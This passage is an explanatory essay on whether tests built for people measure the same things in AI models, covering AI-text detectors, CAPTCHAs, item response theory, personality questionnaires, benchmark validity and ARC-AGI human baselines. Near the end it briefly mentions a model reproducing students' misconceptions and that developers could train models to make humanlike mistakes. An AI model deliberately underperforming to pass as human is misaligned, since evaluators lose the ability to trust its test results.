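|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 495 | at most 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (3.8%) | at most 0.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | none |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English benchmark texts |

(The Decoder reports the figures for Epoch AI's test.)

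The best commercial detectors now rarely misclassify plain English text, whether it was written by a person or by AI. This means the criterion itself has improved, because changing a poor detector's threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

The remaining differences between tools still matter. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and its detector has Originality.ai's error rates from Epoch AI's test. It would flag about 99 of the machine-written essays and about 35 of the human-written ones, so roughly a quarter of the accusations would be false. With Pangram 4's error rate on the web pages, it would probably make no false accusations.

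How often a detector mistakes human writing for AI also depends on which verdicts the user counts as evidence of machine writing. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false alarms when only "AI" verdicts counted. Including "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised GPTZero's false alarm rate about tenfold.

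A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. If 5% of writers faced a rate of 10% and everyone else faced none, the overall rate would be 0.5%. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors may mistake autistic people's writing for AI. It also notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

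Many freely available AI-text detectors remain unreliable for non-native writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the manuscripts as AI-written, MAGE 16.7%, RoBERTa 93.1% and Log-rank 100%. These figures alone cannot show which detectors are good, because one that never flagged anything would also score 0%.

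Park and colleagues also compared the manuscripts with versions that professional editors had corrected. Editing cut MAGE's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Both versions of each manuscript had the same author and content, so the detectors were responding partly to style.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to let people in and keep programs out. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) compared people with programs on several kinds of CAPTCHA.

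| Puzzle | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds compared, accuracy | 50–85% | 85–100% |
| Distorted text, average time | 9–15 seconds | significantly less |
| reCAPTCHA images, average time | 18 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

People took 22 seconds on the image puzzles when these were part of a more natural task, such as creating an account. Average times across all the puzzles ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds.

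If a website allowed one attempt at a puzzle of any kind, these overall ranges would put Youden's index between −0.50 (0.50 − 1.00) and 0 (0.85 − 0.85). At best, the puzzle would be no better than a coin toss at telling people from programs. People's accuracy on distorted text was 50–84%, but the scoring was case-sensitive, so some of their errors may be trivial.

Allowing more attempts helps people pass, but the test still wouldn't keep programs out. If the attempts are independent, someone with a 70% chance of solving each puzzle has a 97% chance of solving at least one of three, and a program with a 96% chance on each would almost never fail all three.

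*Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 people who used reCAPTCHAv2, a widely used system with checkbox and image challenges, on a real website over 13 months. Their solving times varied with education, which has nothing to do with whether they were human. The researchers concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHAv2 and similar systems.

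## Whether scores have the same statistical structure in people and models

A CAPTCHA gives one pass rate for people and one for programs. A longer test also shows which questions each group gets wrong most often and which abilities tend to occur together. If these patterns differ, the same total score may mean different things for a person and a model.

Suppose a science test has two questions about facts and two about reading graphs.

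| Question | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Fact 2 | 50% | 90% |
| Graph 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Graph 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

The averages match only because the examiner chose two questions of each kind. With three fact questions and one graph question, people would average 60% and models 80%, so with a pass mark of 70%, the average person would fail and the average model would pass. With three graph questions and one fact question, the results would be reversed.

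*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a real chemistry test. The study compared 931 students with six chatbots on 22 multiple-choice questions, running each chatbot 20 times. The chatbots were an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Question | Students correct | Chatbot runs correct |
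|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 71.4% | 76.3% |

Across the 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' percentages have a correlation of about −0.07, so knowing which questions were hard for students would not help predict which were hard for the chatbots. The chatbots had to read figures and formulas from a PDF, so some of their errors may have little to do with chemistry. The averages also combine two generations of chatbots, so a question answered correctly in half the runs could be one that all the newer chatbots can answer.

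### Which questions are hard

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of people who answer it correctly, but this depends on who takes the test. *Item response theory* separates the test-taker's ability from the features of the question. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. For a question with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, someone with an ability of 0 has a 62.5% chance of getting it right, and someone with an ability of 2 has a 91% chance.

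*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested whether 18 open models could stand in for students when developers try out new questions. It used 549 questions on reading, US history and economics from a national American assessment, and 504 reading questions for learners of English. For each model, the study correlated the probability given to the right answer with the share of students who chose it, because a model that resembles students should give the right answer a lower probability on questions that students find harder.

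The correlations were highest for one level of the English learners' questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. In a second analysis using item response theory, some models had negative correlations for fourth-grade history, meaning they tended to be more confident on questions that students found harder. The correlations were not clearly higher for larger models.

A model's confidence differs from its success, because a model could get every question right while being surer of some answers than others. The models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are also no longer current.

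People and models seem to share more of their difficulties in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan found that changing one word in a question about causes led both to make similar mistakes. The overlap therefore seems to depend on the subject.

A question can also be harder for one group because that group knows less. To allow for this, test developers compare people with the same score on the rest of the test. If one group still does worse on the question, it shows *differential item functioning*. Wordy mathematics questions, for example, may show it for people with limited English.

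Zeinfeld and colleagues used a standard method to compare chatbots, as a group, with students who had the same score on the rest of the test. The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions, of which four were easier for the chatbots and six were harder.

This method can miss an advantage that applies to the whole test. If a chatbot saw all the questions in training, and this made each one easier by about the same amount, its score on the rest of the test would rise too. The method would then compare it with stronger students and might not flag any question.

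### Factor analysis and measurement invariance

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many scores. If vocabulary scores rise with grammar scores, and algebra scores rise with geometry scores, but the two pairs are only weakly related, two factors would explain the pattern, and researchers might name them verbal and mathematical ability. A score's *loading* is how strongly it depends on a factor. Exploratory factor analysis looks for whatever factors fit the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure researchers specified beforehand.

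*Measurement invariance* is the property that a given score reflects the same level of the same construct in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the score on question *i* as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait, λ_i is the loading, α_i is the expected score when the trait is zero, and ε_i is random error. Invariance requires that

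F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F gives the probabilities of different scores and *g* is the group. In other words, once we know how much of the trait a test-taker has, their group tells us nothing more about how they are likely to score.

Researchers usually check this in three steps, which *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) summarises.

| Step | What has to match in the two groups |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor |
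| Metric | The loadings (λ) |
| Scalar | The starting points (α) |

For example, suppose a person's expected score is 10 + 2ξ and a model's is 30 + 2ξ, where ξ is ability. The loadings match but the starting points don't, so a score of 70 corresponds to an ability of 30 in a person and 20 in a model. People would therefore need more ability than models to reach a pass mark of 70. If the model's expected score were 10 + ξ instead, the loadings would differ, and a model would need an ability of 60 to reach the same mark.

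The definition of invariance assumes that everyone in both groups has the trait, according to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). A check for invariance therefore can't show whether models have the trait.

### Ability scores across many models

MMLU is a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and people often treat a model's total score as a measure of its general ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimates the difficulty of every question from the answers of 1,000 open models and concludes that the total score mainly measures recall of facts, not reasoning.

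They divided the questions into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and everything else. Ability in the two parts correlated at 0.965, so models that were good at one were nearly always good at the other. But because 78% of the questions are outside STEM, the total score reflects non-STEM ability more closely. Someone who chose the 50 models with the best totals would miss about 11 of the 50 best at STEM.

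Paquin and Jain also looked for features of the wording that predict difficulty. Questions with more names of people, places and other specific things were harder in STEM but not elsewhere. Of the nine features, only this one had an effect that clearly differed between the two parts after all the statistical corrections, and the nine together explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. This is weak evidence for a conclusion about recall and reasoning. The conclusion gets some further support from an earlier finding they cite, that reasoning step by step did not improve models' scores on MMLU but helped a lot on its successor, MMLU-Pro.

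No people took part, so the study can't show whether people's scores on the same questions would have the same structure. The same is true of *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which reports three factors in the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions, named quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. But each factor depended mostly on questions from a different benchmark, so it may partly reflect that benchmark's format or how familiar the models were with its questions.

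Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor that looks like a general ability may only track model size, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found with the standard method. Similarly, running speed and vocabulary would correlate in a sample of children aged 4 to 12 because both increase with age, not because one talent produces both.

The same work proposes a *structured capabilities model*, in which size affects several separate capabilities, which in turn affect benchmark scores. The model allows for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on *scaling laws*, formulas that relate performance to size.

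A factor that tracks model size could still reflect real ability, since larger models may be better at reasoning. But we can't tell from the factor which ability has improved. Schapiro and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with creativity tests, so they adjusted their correlations for general capability.

### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have studied the structure of models' answers most closely on personality questionnaires, which nobody passes or fails. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave a 60-question personality test to 365 people and collected nearly 400 sets of answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The six expected traits fitted the people's answers only moderately well, and the same analysis produced no usable result for either model. A later version of GPT-4 gave the same answer every time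 to some questions, which made factor analysis impossible.

More recent studies have compared many models with each other. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models on the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, which made them practically a single trait.

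*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance between models. This is a share of the differences between models, not of all the variation, so it does not conflict with the 3%. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree with statements about inner experience and disagree with socially desirable ones. A model's results on questionnaires about empathy and mindfulness may therefore partly reflect one general habit of answering.

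*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Big Five questions. The 20,993 people differed mainly in their traits, while the 56 models differed mainly in response bias, the tendency to favour one end of the answer scale whatever the question.

A habit like that can produce a normal-looking score. Personality tests often include reversed questions, such as "I am quiet" in a measure of sociability, and examiners flip the answers to these before adding up the score. A respondent who chose 4 out of 5 for five ordinary questions and five reversed ones would average 3.0. Sühr and colleagues give human averages of 2.89 to 3.66 on one such test, so a procedure that gives the same answer regardless of the question could score like an ordinary person. LLaMA2's near-perfect score on the faux pas test probably came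 from a similar habit.

### Whether AI needs its own tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

One of their arguments is *population mismatch*. Developers calibrate a test on a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, and its questions may work differently for other groups. We would not use the SAT, which is for older teenagers, to assess young children, and human tests were not calibrated on language models either. Another is *construct mismatch*, meaning that the trait being tested may not apply to models. Psychologists based their account of personality on how people with bodies and social lives differ from each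 other, and models may differ in ways that no human trait describes.

Construct mismatch is a more serious problem for personality than for many abilities. If we only want to know whether a model can answer a certain kind of chemistry question, its answers are direct evidence, and we don't need to compare it with students. Invariance matters when someone concludes that a chatbot that scores 76% knows more chemistry than a student who scores 71%. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can be informative, but they object to assuming, without checking, that the scores measure the same trait.

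Test developers might be able to recalibrate human tests for models, as they do when they translate a test or use it with a new age group. Some evidence supports this. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a method that inferred models' values from their free writing and largely reproduced the structure psychologists expect. Another study added choices in detailed scenarios to a personality questionnaire and found sensible relationships between traits.

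Zierahn and colleagues also found that questions adapted for models could describe them adequately, while the original human questions did not. But when they gave the models the questionnaire that had done best on this check, the answers still did not recover the five traits.

For ability tests, an obvious fix is to drop questions that work differently in the two groups. Without the ten questions flagged in the chemistry test, the students' average would rise from 71% to 73% and the chatbots' from 76% to 85%. Whether this comparison is fairer depends on why those questions worked differently. Dropping a question may remove an irrelevant difficulty if the chatbots misread a diagram, but it hides a real weakness if they didn't understand the chemistry.

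Developers could instead estimate difficulty from models' answers alone, as Paquin and Jain did. This would help rank models, but a score on that scale would not correspond to any level of human ability. A test made only for AI has the same drawback. If people can't take it, we also can't check how many able people would fail it.

### Too few independent models

Researchers need many independent test-takers to estimate structure reliably, but many models are copies of one another or closely related. Only 869 of the 1,000 models in the MMLU study were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Two random halves of the sample gave almost identical estimates of difficulty (a correlation of 0.99), but each half must have contained models closely related to some in the other.

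Running the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Twenty runs of a chatbot are more like one student sitting an exam 20 times than like 20 students. If each chatbot has *m* runs whose results correlate at ρ, then *n* runs in total tell us as much about the group's average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent test-takers. The chemistry study had 120 runs, 20 for each chatbot. If ρ were 0.8, they would be worth only about seven independent test-takers.

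Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students. This check was sensible, but it does not address the repetition, because each group contained different students.

Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population because it has learned from the writing of many people. They acknowledge that a model may be more like a single average person, in which case its repeated answers cannot validate a questionnaire.

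Researchers can also ask a model to play many different people, but the scores may vary less than real people's. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), the spread of the personas' scores was about three-fifths of that of people's scores for computer skills and about three-quarters for mobile-device skills.

### Different structures and missing abilities

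Even with enough independent models, finding that their scores have a different structure from people's wouldn't prove that models lack an ability. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus may struggle with different sums than someone who learned on paper, but both can do arithmetic.

Factor analysis also describes only how test-takers differ. If every model got every arithmetic question right, their scores would not differ, so the analysis would find no arithmetic factor even though all the models could do the sums.

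A matching structure doesn't prove that the trait is present either. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, researchers gave 14 models the answers of 272 people to one psychological questionnaire and asked the models to predict their answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the pattern of correlations between questionnaires found in the human answers, but the correlations were stronger. A model that has learned which answers tend to go together can therefore reproduce the structure of human personality without having a personality.

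This kind of imitation is harder on an ability test, because the imitator has to miss the same questions as the people it imitates. But Claude Opus 5 nearly always managed this in Yeltekin's experiment with student misconceptions. A developer could probably train a model to make humanlike mistakes.

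## How to design a criterion that works at both ends

Someone who designs a test for both people and AI systems can avoid many of these errors by doing eight things in order:

1. State the construct and what a pass is supposed to show.
2. Decide which people should pass, and find evidence outside the test that they have the ability.
3. Remove demands that have nothing to do with the ability.
4. Build no-ability baselines.
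5. Add altered items, and check that people with the ability can answer them.
6. Set the pass mark.
7. Report the rates of false exclusion and false admission.
8. Compare the results with performance outside the test.

### An example: planning journeys

Suppose a charity wants to test whether volunteers and chatbots can plan journeys by public transport. A pass should mean that travellers who follow the test-taker's plans will usually arrive on time. A route-finding program might pass without understanding anything about travel, but if its plans work, the pass is correct. The pass would be a false admission only if the charity took it to show something more, such as an understanding of what a traveller needs.

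To find people who should pass, the charity asks adults to make two journeys to unfamiliar addresses using only a printed timetable, and selects those who arrive on time for both. The second journey makes it less likely that someone qualifies by luck. Recruiting only travel agents would be a mistake, because most people who can plan a journey might still fail a test that travel agents pass.

The charity then removes irrelevant demands, such as small print and a strict time limit. For a chatbot, these may include giving its answer in an unusual format. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing skills like this separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake doesn't look like a lack of ability. Reading a photograph of a timetable is an irrelevant demand if travellers will always type their questions, but not if they will send photographs.

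The no-ability baselines follow crude rules. One always takes the first departure, one picks a route at random, and one answers from the multiple-choice options without the timetable. If taking the first departure is usually right, the charity needs more questions in which a later express overtakes a slower train.

Some altered items cancel a train on the best route, which should change the answer, and others cancel a train that is no use for the journey, which should not. Without the second kind, a test-taker could do well by switching routes whenever it saw the word "cancelled". The charity tries all the altered items on qualified people first and rewrites any that confuse them.

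To set the pass mark, the charity runs a pilot with 100 qualified people and 20 baselines.

| Pass mark | Qualified people who pass | Baselines that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 5 |
| 60% | 97 | 1 |
| 70% | 93 | 0 |
| 80% | 74 | 0 |

Of these four marks, 70% is the lowest at which every baseline fails. If no mark had kept both errors low, the charity would have had to change the questions. It should choose the mark before seeing any chatbot's score, so that nobody can adjust the mark to get a particular verdict.

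### Calculating the error rates

The charity chose the mark that looked best in the pilot, so the pilot results probably make the test look better than it is. The charity needs new test-takers to estimate the error rates.

Suppose 184 of 200 new qualified people pass. The other 16 are false exclusions, a rate of 8%. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 5% and 13%.

If no baseline passes, the rate of false admission could still be well above zero. Let *p* be the share of all imitators that would pass. The chance that *n* randomly chosen imitators all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

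p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Baselines tested, none passing | Upper bound on false admission | Youden's index at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.66 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.87 |

(The index uses the 92% pass rate of the qualified people.)

This bound is only a guide because designers choose their baselines instead of drawing them at random from all possible imitators. Testing sixty variations on taking the first train would reveal little more than testing one. Someone could also build a program to beat the test. The charity should therefore publish what each baseline does and how it scored, so that others can look for shortcuts it missed.

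It should also test people who missed both appointments, because a test can reject every crude rule and still pass people who cannot plan a journey.

Finally, the charity gives real travellers some plans from test-takers who passed and some from those who failed. If 90% of travellers arrive on time with the first set and 88% with the second, the test is little help in choosing a planner. The charity can also discover abilities that the test left out. A chatbot that plans well from a complete written question might never ask whether the traveller can climb stairs, just as the models in the Oxford medical trial did worse when they had to get the facts from patients.

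### What benchmark designers usually do

Most benchmark designers skip several of these steps. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
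| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its judgements are also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

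In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the designers relied entirely on questions that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they relied on them partly. The review's example is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review makes eight recommendations:

- Define what the benchmark measures.
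- Measure nothing else.
- Choose representative questions.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused material.
- Prepare for questions to leak into training data.
- Compare models statistically.
- Analyse their errors.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

It applies them to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning. The creators of GSM8K gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less. The review suggests building this allowance into the benchmark by accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and having the scoring program calculate the result. It also recommends keeping some problems secret, because models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind.

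These recommendations would prevent many bad benchmarks, but none of the eight checklists includes a no-ability baseline or scores from people known to have the ability. A benchmark could satisfy every item and still fail able people while passing a system that relies on a simple trick.

### What "humans can do it" means

A human baseline can describe what a typical person can do or what at least one person on a panel once did. The difference is large in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles run by the ARC Prize foundation. The researcher François Chollet designed the series to be easy for people and hard for machines. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, players get a small turn-based game with no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal.

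ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, received the same information as the AI systems, and did not know the study was related to AI. They earned about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they completed.

ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people completed each one. It has published the results of 342 attempts at 25 of the 135 games. How well people appear to have done in those attempts varies greatly depending on what we count.

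| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Games that at least two players completed | 25 of 25 |
| Games that at least half of the players completed | 10 of 25 |
| Games that every player completed | 1 of 25 |
| Attempts that ended in success | 145 of 342 (42%) |

People therefore failed more often than they succeeded. ARC Prize also dropped or revised games that were too difficult, so the 100% figure partly reflects how it chose the games. If only one person in five can complete a game, a random panel of ten still has a 62% chance of including at least two people who can.

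Some of the failures may have more to do with time or motivation than with ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants received $115 in base pay and tried about nine games per session, or one every ten minutes. At the average success rate, a participant would complete about four games and earn $19 in bonuses, so most of the pay didn't depend on success.

The scoring also leaves out people who got stuck. It compares the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. Only two of the 14 people who tried one game reached the end, so the published data on its last level come from those two. A system that scores 100% has roughly matched the people who succeeded, and they did better than the typical participant.

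ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best player, but switched to the median because an early lucky choice could set a standard that later players had little chance of matching. Forum commenter momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the formula also penalises extra actions quadratically. Under such a rule, a player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit instead of 50%.

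A report of a human baseline should at least describe how the researchers recruited and paid participants, how much time and help participants had, and how many attempts they made. It should also include individual scores, so that readers can work out how many people would reach any pass mark. ARC Prize has published much of this, so anyone can check what it means by "solvable". A majority vote, which Street and colleagues' theory-of-mind study used to represent adults, hides individual scores.

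### How quickly models caught up

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use coloured-grid puzzles like those in LeGris and colleagues' study of human and machine errors. Language models that answered without reasoning first did badly on the first version. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, later scored 75.7% on it within the cost limit and 87.5% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

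ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The best models now score over 90% on all three versions. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except those in the last column, which come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, leaderboard | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
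| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |

The first version of ARC-AGI can no longer rank the leading models, since at least ten have the same score. GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, just over five months after the test's release.

The gap between the last two columns comes from what the model can carry over from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

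OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard setup held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved and long histories condensed, the model completed all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game, which eight of the 11 people who tried it completed.

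People don't forget their reasoning after every move. If the test is meant to measure learning an unfamiliar game, losing that reasoning is an irrelevant difficulty, and the adapter makes the comparison fairer. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes, and it values using the same setup for every company. Those are good reasons to report the standard score too, but that score partly measures note-taking.

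A setup can also give a model too much help. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup that let it write and run its own programs. People had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more actions than people even when it completed a game.

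The official scores come from games outside the public set, so a model couldn't get them just by memorising the public solutions. But models might still have benefited from practising on similar games. Players and AI systems have submitted nearly a million results on the public games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that leading models' reasoning was still limited by the knowledge they had been trained on, which created new forms of contamination.

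### Simple programs that solve the puzzles

Much simpler systems can solve some of the grid puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes their program, which has no neural network and searches for short rules that fit a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

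These programs may have some of the ability being tested, even though they look like baselines with none. If the puzzles are meant to test whether someone can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, a program that finds the rule has done what the test requires. Case and Danger describe its performance as "non-trivial fluid intelligence", the capacity to solve new problems. Anyone who thinks the program lacks that capacity needs to say what else the capacity involves and then test for it.

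A clearer baseline for ARC-AGI-3 would choose each action at random. It probably wouldn't get far in games with many levels, but its score would show how much credit a player can earn by luck.

### Choosing questions because models fail them

ARC Prize designs each version of its test to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't. When it released the human data in April 2026, it wrote that we do not yet have AGI and called the data "the receipt". One objection is that choosing questions because models fail them builds the models' failure into the test.

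For example, suppose a model and a typical person each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 300 questions the model got wrong, the model will score 0% and the person will still score about 70%, even though they did equally well on the full set.

Testing the same model again would show whether its mistakes were random. If they were, it would score about 70% this time. If it failed the same questions again, its weaknesses would be real, but the selected questions would still exaggerate how common they are. These questions also put closely related models at a disadvantage, because those models may share the weaknesses.

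A designer can reduce the problem by reporting how many questions they discarded and keeping a random sample of the original 1,000 for comparison. They should also judge models on new questions that were not used in the selection.

How serious the objection is depends on the claim being tested. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can", and to do so as efficiently. A single skill that people can learn and a system can't refutes the claim that the system can learn every skill people can, however the designer found that skill. Searching for failures is a reasonable way to test a universal claim like this, but a poor way to estimate how often a model fails or how far behind people it is.

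If "a human" means some human or other, no individual person meets ARC Prize's definition, just as none meets Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence. Failing to meet ARC Prize's definition therefore doesn't show that a system is less intelligent than a person.

The objection applies less strongly to ARC-AGI-3 itself. ARC Prize says it chose a *kind* of task that was difficult for AI, which is less extreme than keeping only the individual questions that a model got wrong. Models released later passed, so the design did not guarantee failure. ARC Prize also said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it did not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI after its result.

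However, repeating the process indefinitely is risky. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas. If people conclude that AI lacks general intelligence each time it fails the newest test, they will keep concluding this for as long as anyone can find a task on which it does worse than humans. It would help if they said in advance what result would change their minds.

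### Replacing the pass mark with a profile

Another approach is to report a separate score for each ability. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scores 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6% on the three ARC-AGI versions, which shows that it is good at the grid puzzles in the first two and very poor at the games in the third. A reader who saw only its 60% average might think it was moderately good at all three.

The quality of a profile depends on which abilities it includes. Freiesleben (2026) proposes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers choose these abilities before they write a benchmark. A *nomological network* is a map of how a construct should relate to particular tasks and to other constructs. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955.

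Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. For reasoning, it would work roughly like this:

1. Draw the network. Reasoning might consist of continuing sequences, judging logical arguments and planning. It should go together with working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, but be largely independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build and check a separate test for each task.
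3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see whether it correlates with other abilities as expected.
4. If it doesn't, revise the tests or the network.

The network's predictions can therefore turn out to be false. If a benchmark for reasoning correlated more strongly with vocabulary than with other reasoning tests, designers would have reason to doubt that it measures reasoning.

Freiesleben suggests starting with an established theory of human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning people expect, and changing the theory if models turn out to be different. When results don't fit the theory, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing. But a model might also reason well with an unusual mixture of strengths, and requiring it to match the human pattern could then be another way of wrongly excluding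 it.

Model size complicates the third step, because it could make reasoning and emotional intelligence correlate strongly across models even if both tests were sound. Researchers would need many unrelated models and would have to compare models of similar size or adjust for size.

A profile that scores each ability separately also needs more questions than a single overall score. Someone who can answer 80% of questions of a certain kind will typically score within about 6 percentage points of that on a 40-question test. If the designer divides the 40 questions among four abilities, each score depends on only 10 questions, and the typical error doubles to about 13 points. Keeping the original precision for every ability would take 160 questions.

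Someone also has to decide how to use a profile. If the charity required a pass on each of four abilities, and 92% of qualified people passed each one independently, only 72% would pass all four, so the rate of false exclusion would rise from 8% to 28%. Averaging the four scores would avoid this, but a chatbot that knew the timetables very well could then pass even if it couldn't cope with a cancelled train.

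A single pass mark costs the least and gives a clear decision, but it doesn't show which abilities produced the score. The ARC-AGI approach provides unfamiliar questions, but designers have to keep paying for new ones. If each of the 458 participants attended once, their base pay alone came to between $53,000 and $60,000. Each run of GPT-6 Astra on the games cost another $17,000 to $50,000.

The charity could reasonably combine a pass mark with a profile. It might require a minimum score for handling cancellations, where a mistake can leave someone stranded, and use the average for everything else. It would then have to re-estimate both error rates for the combined rule.
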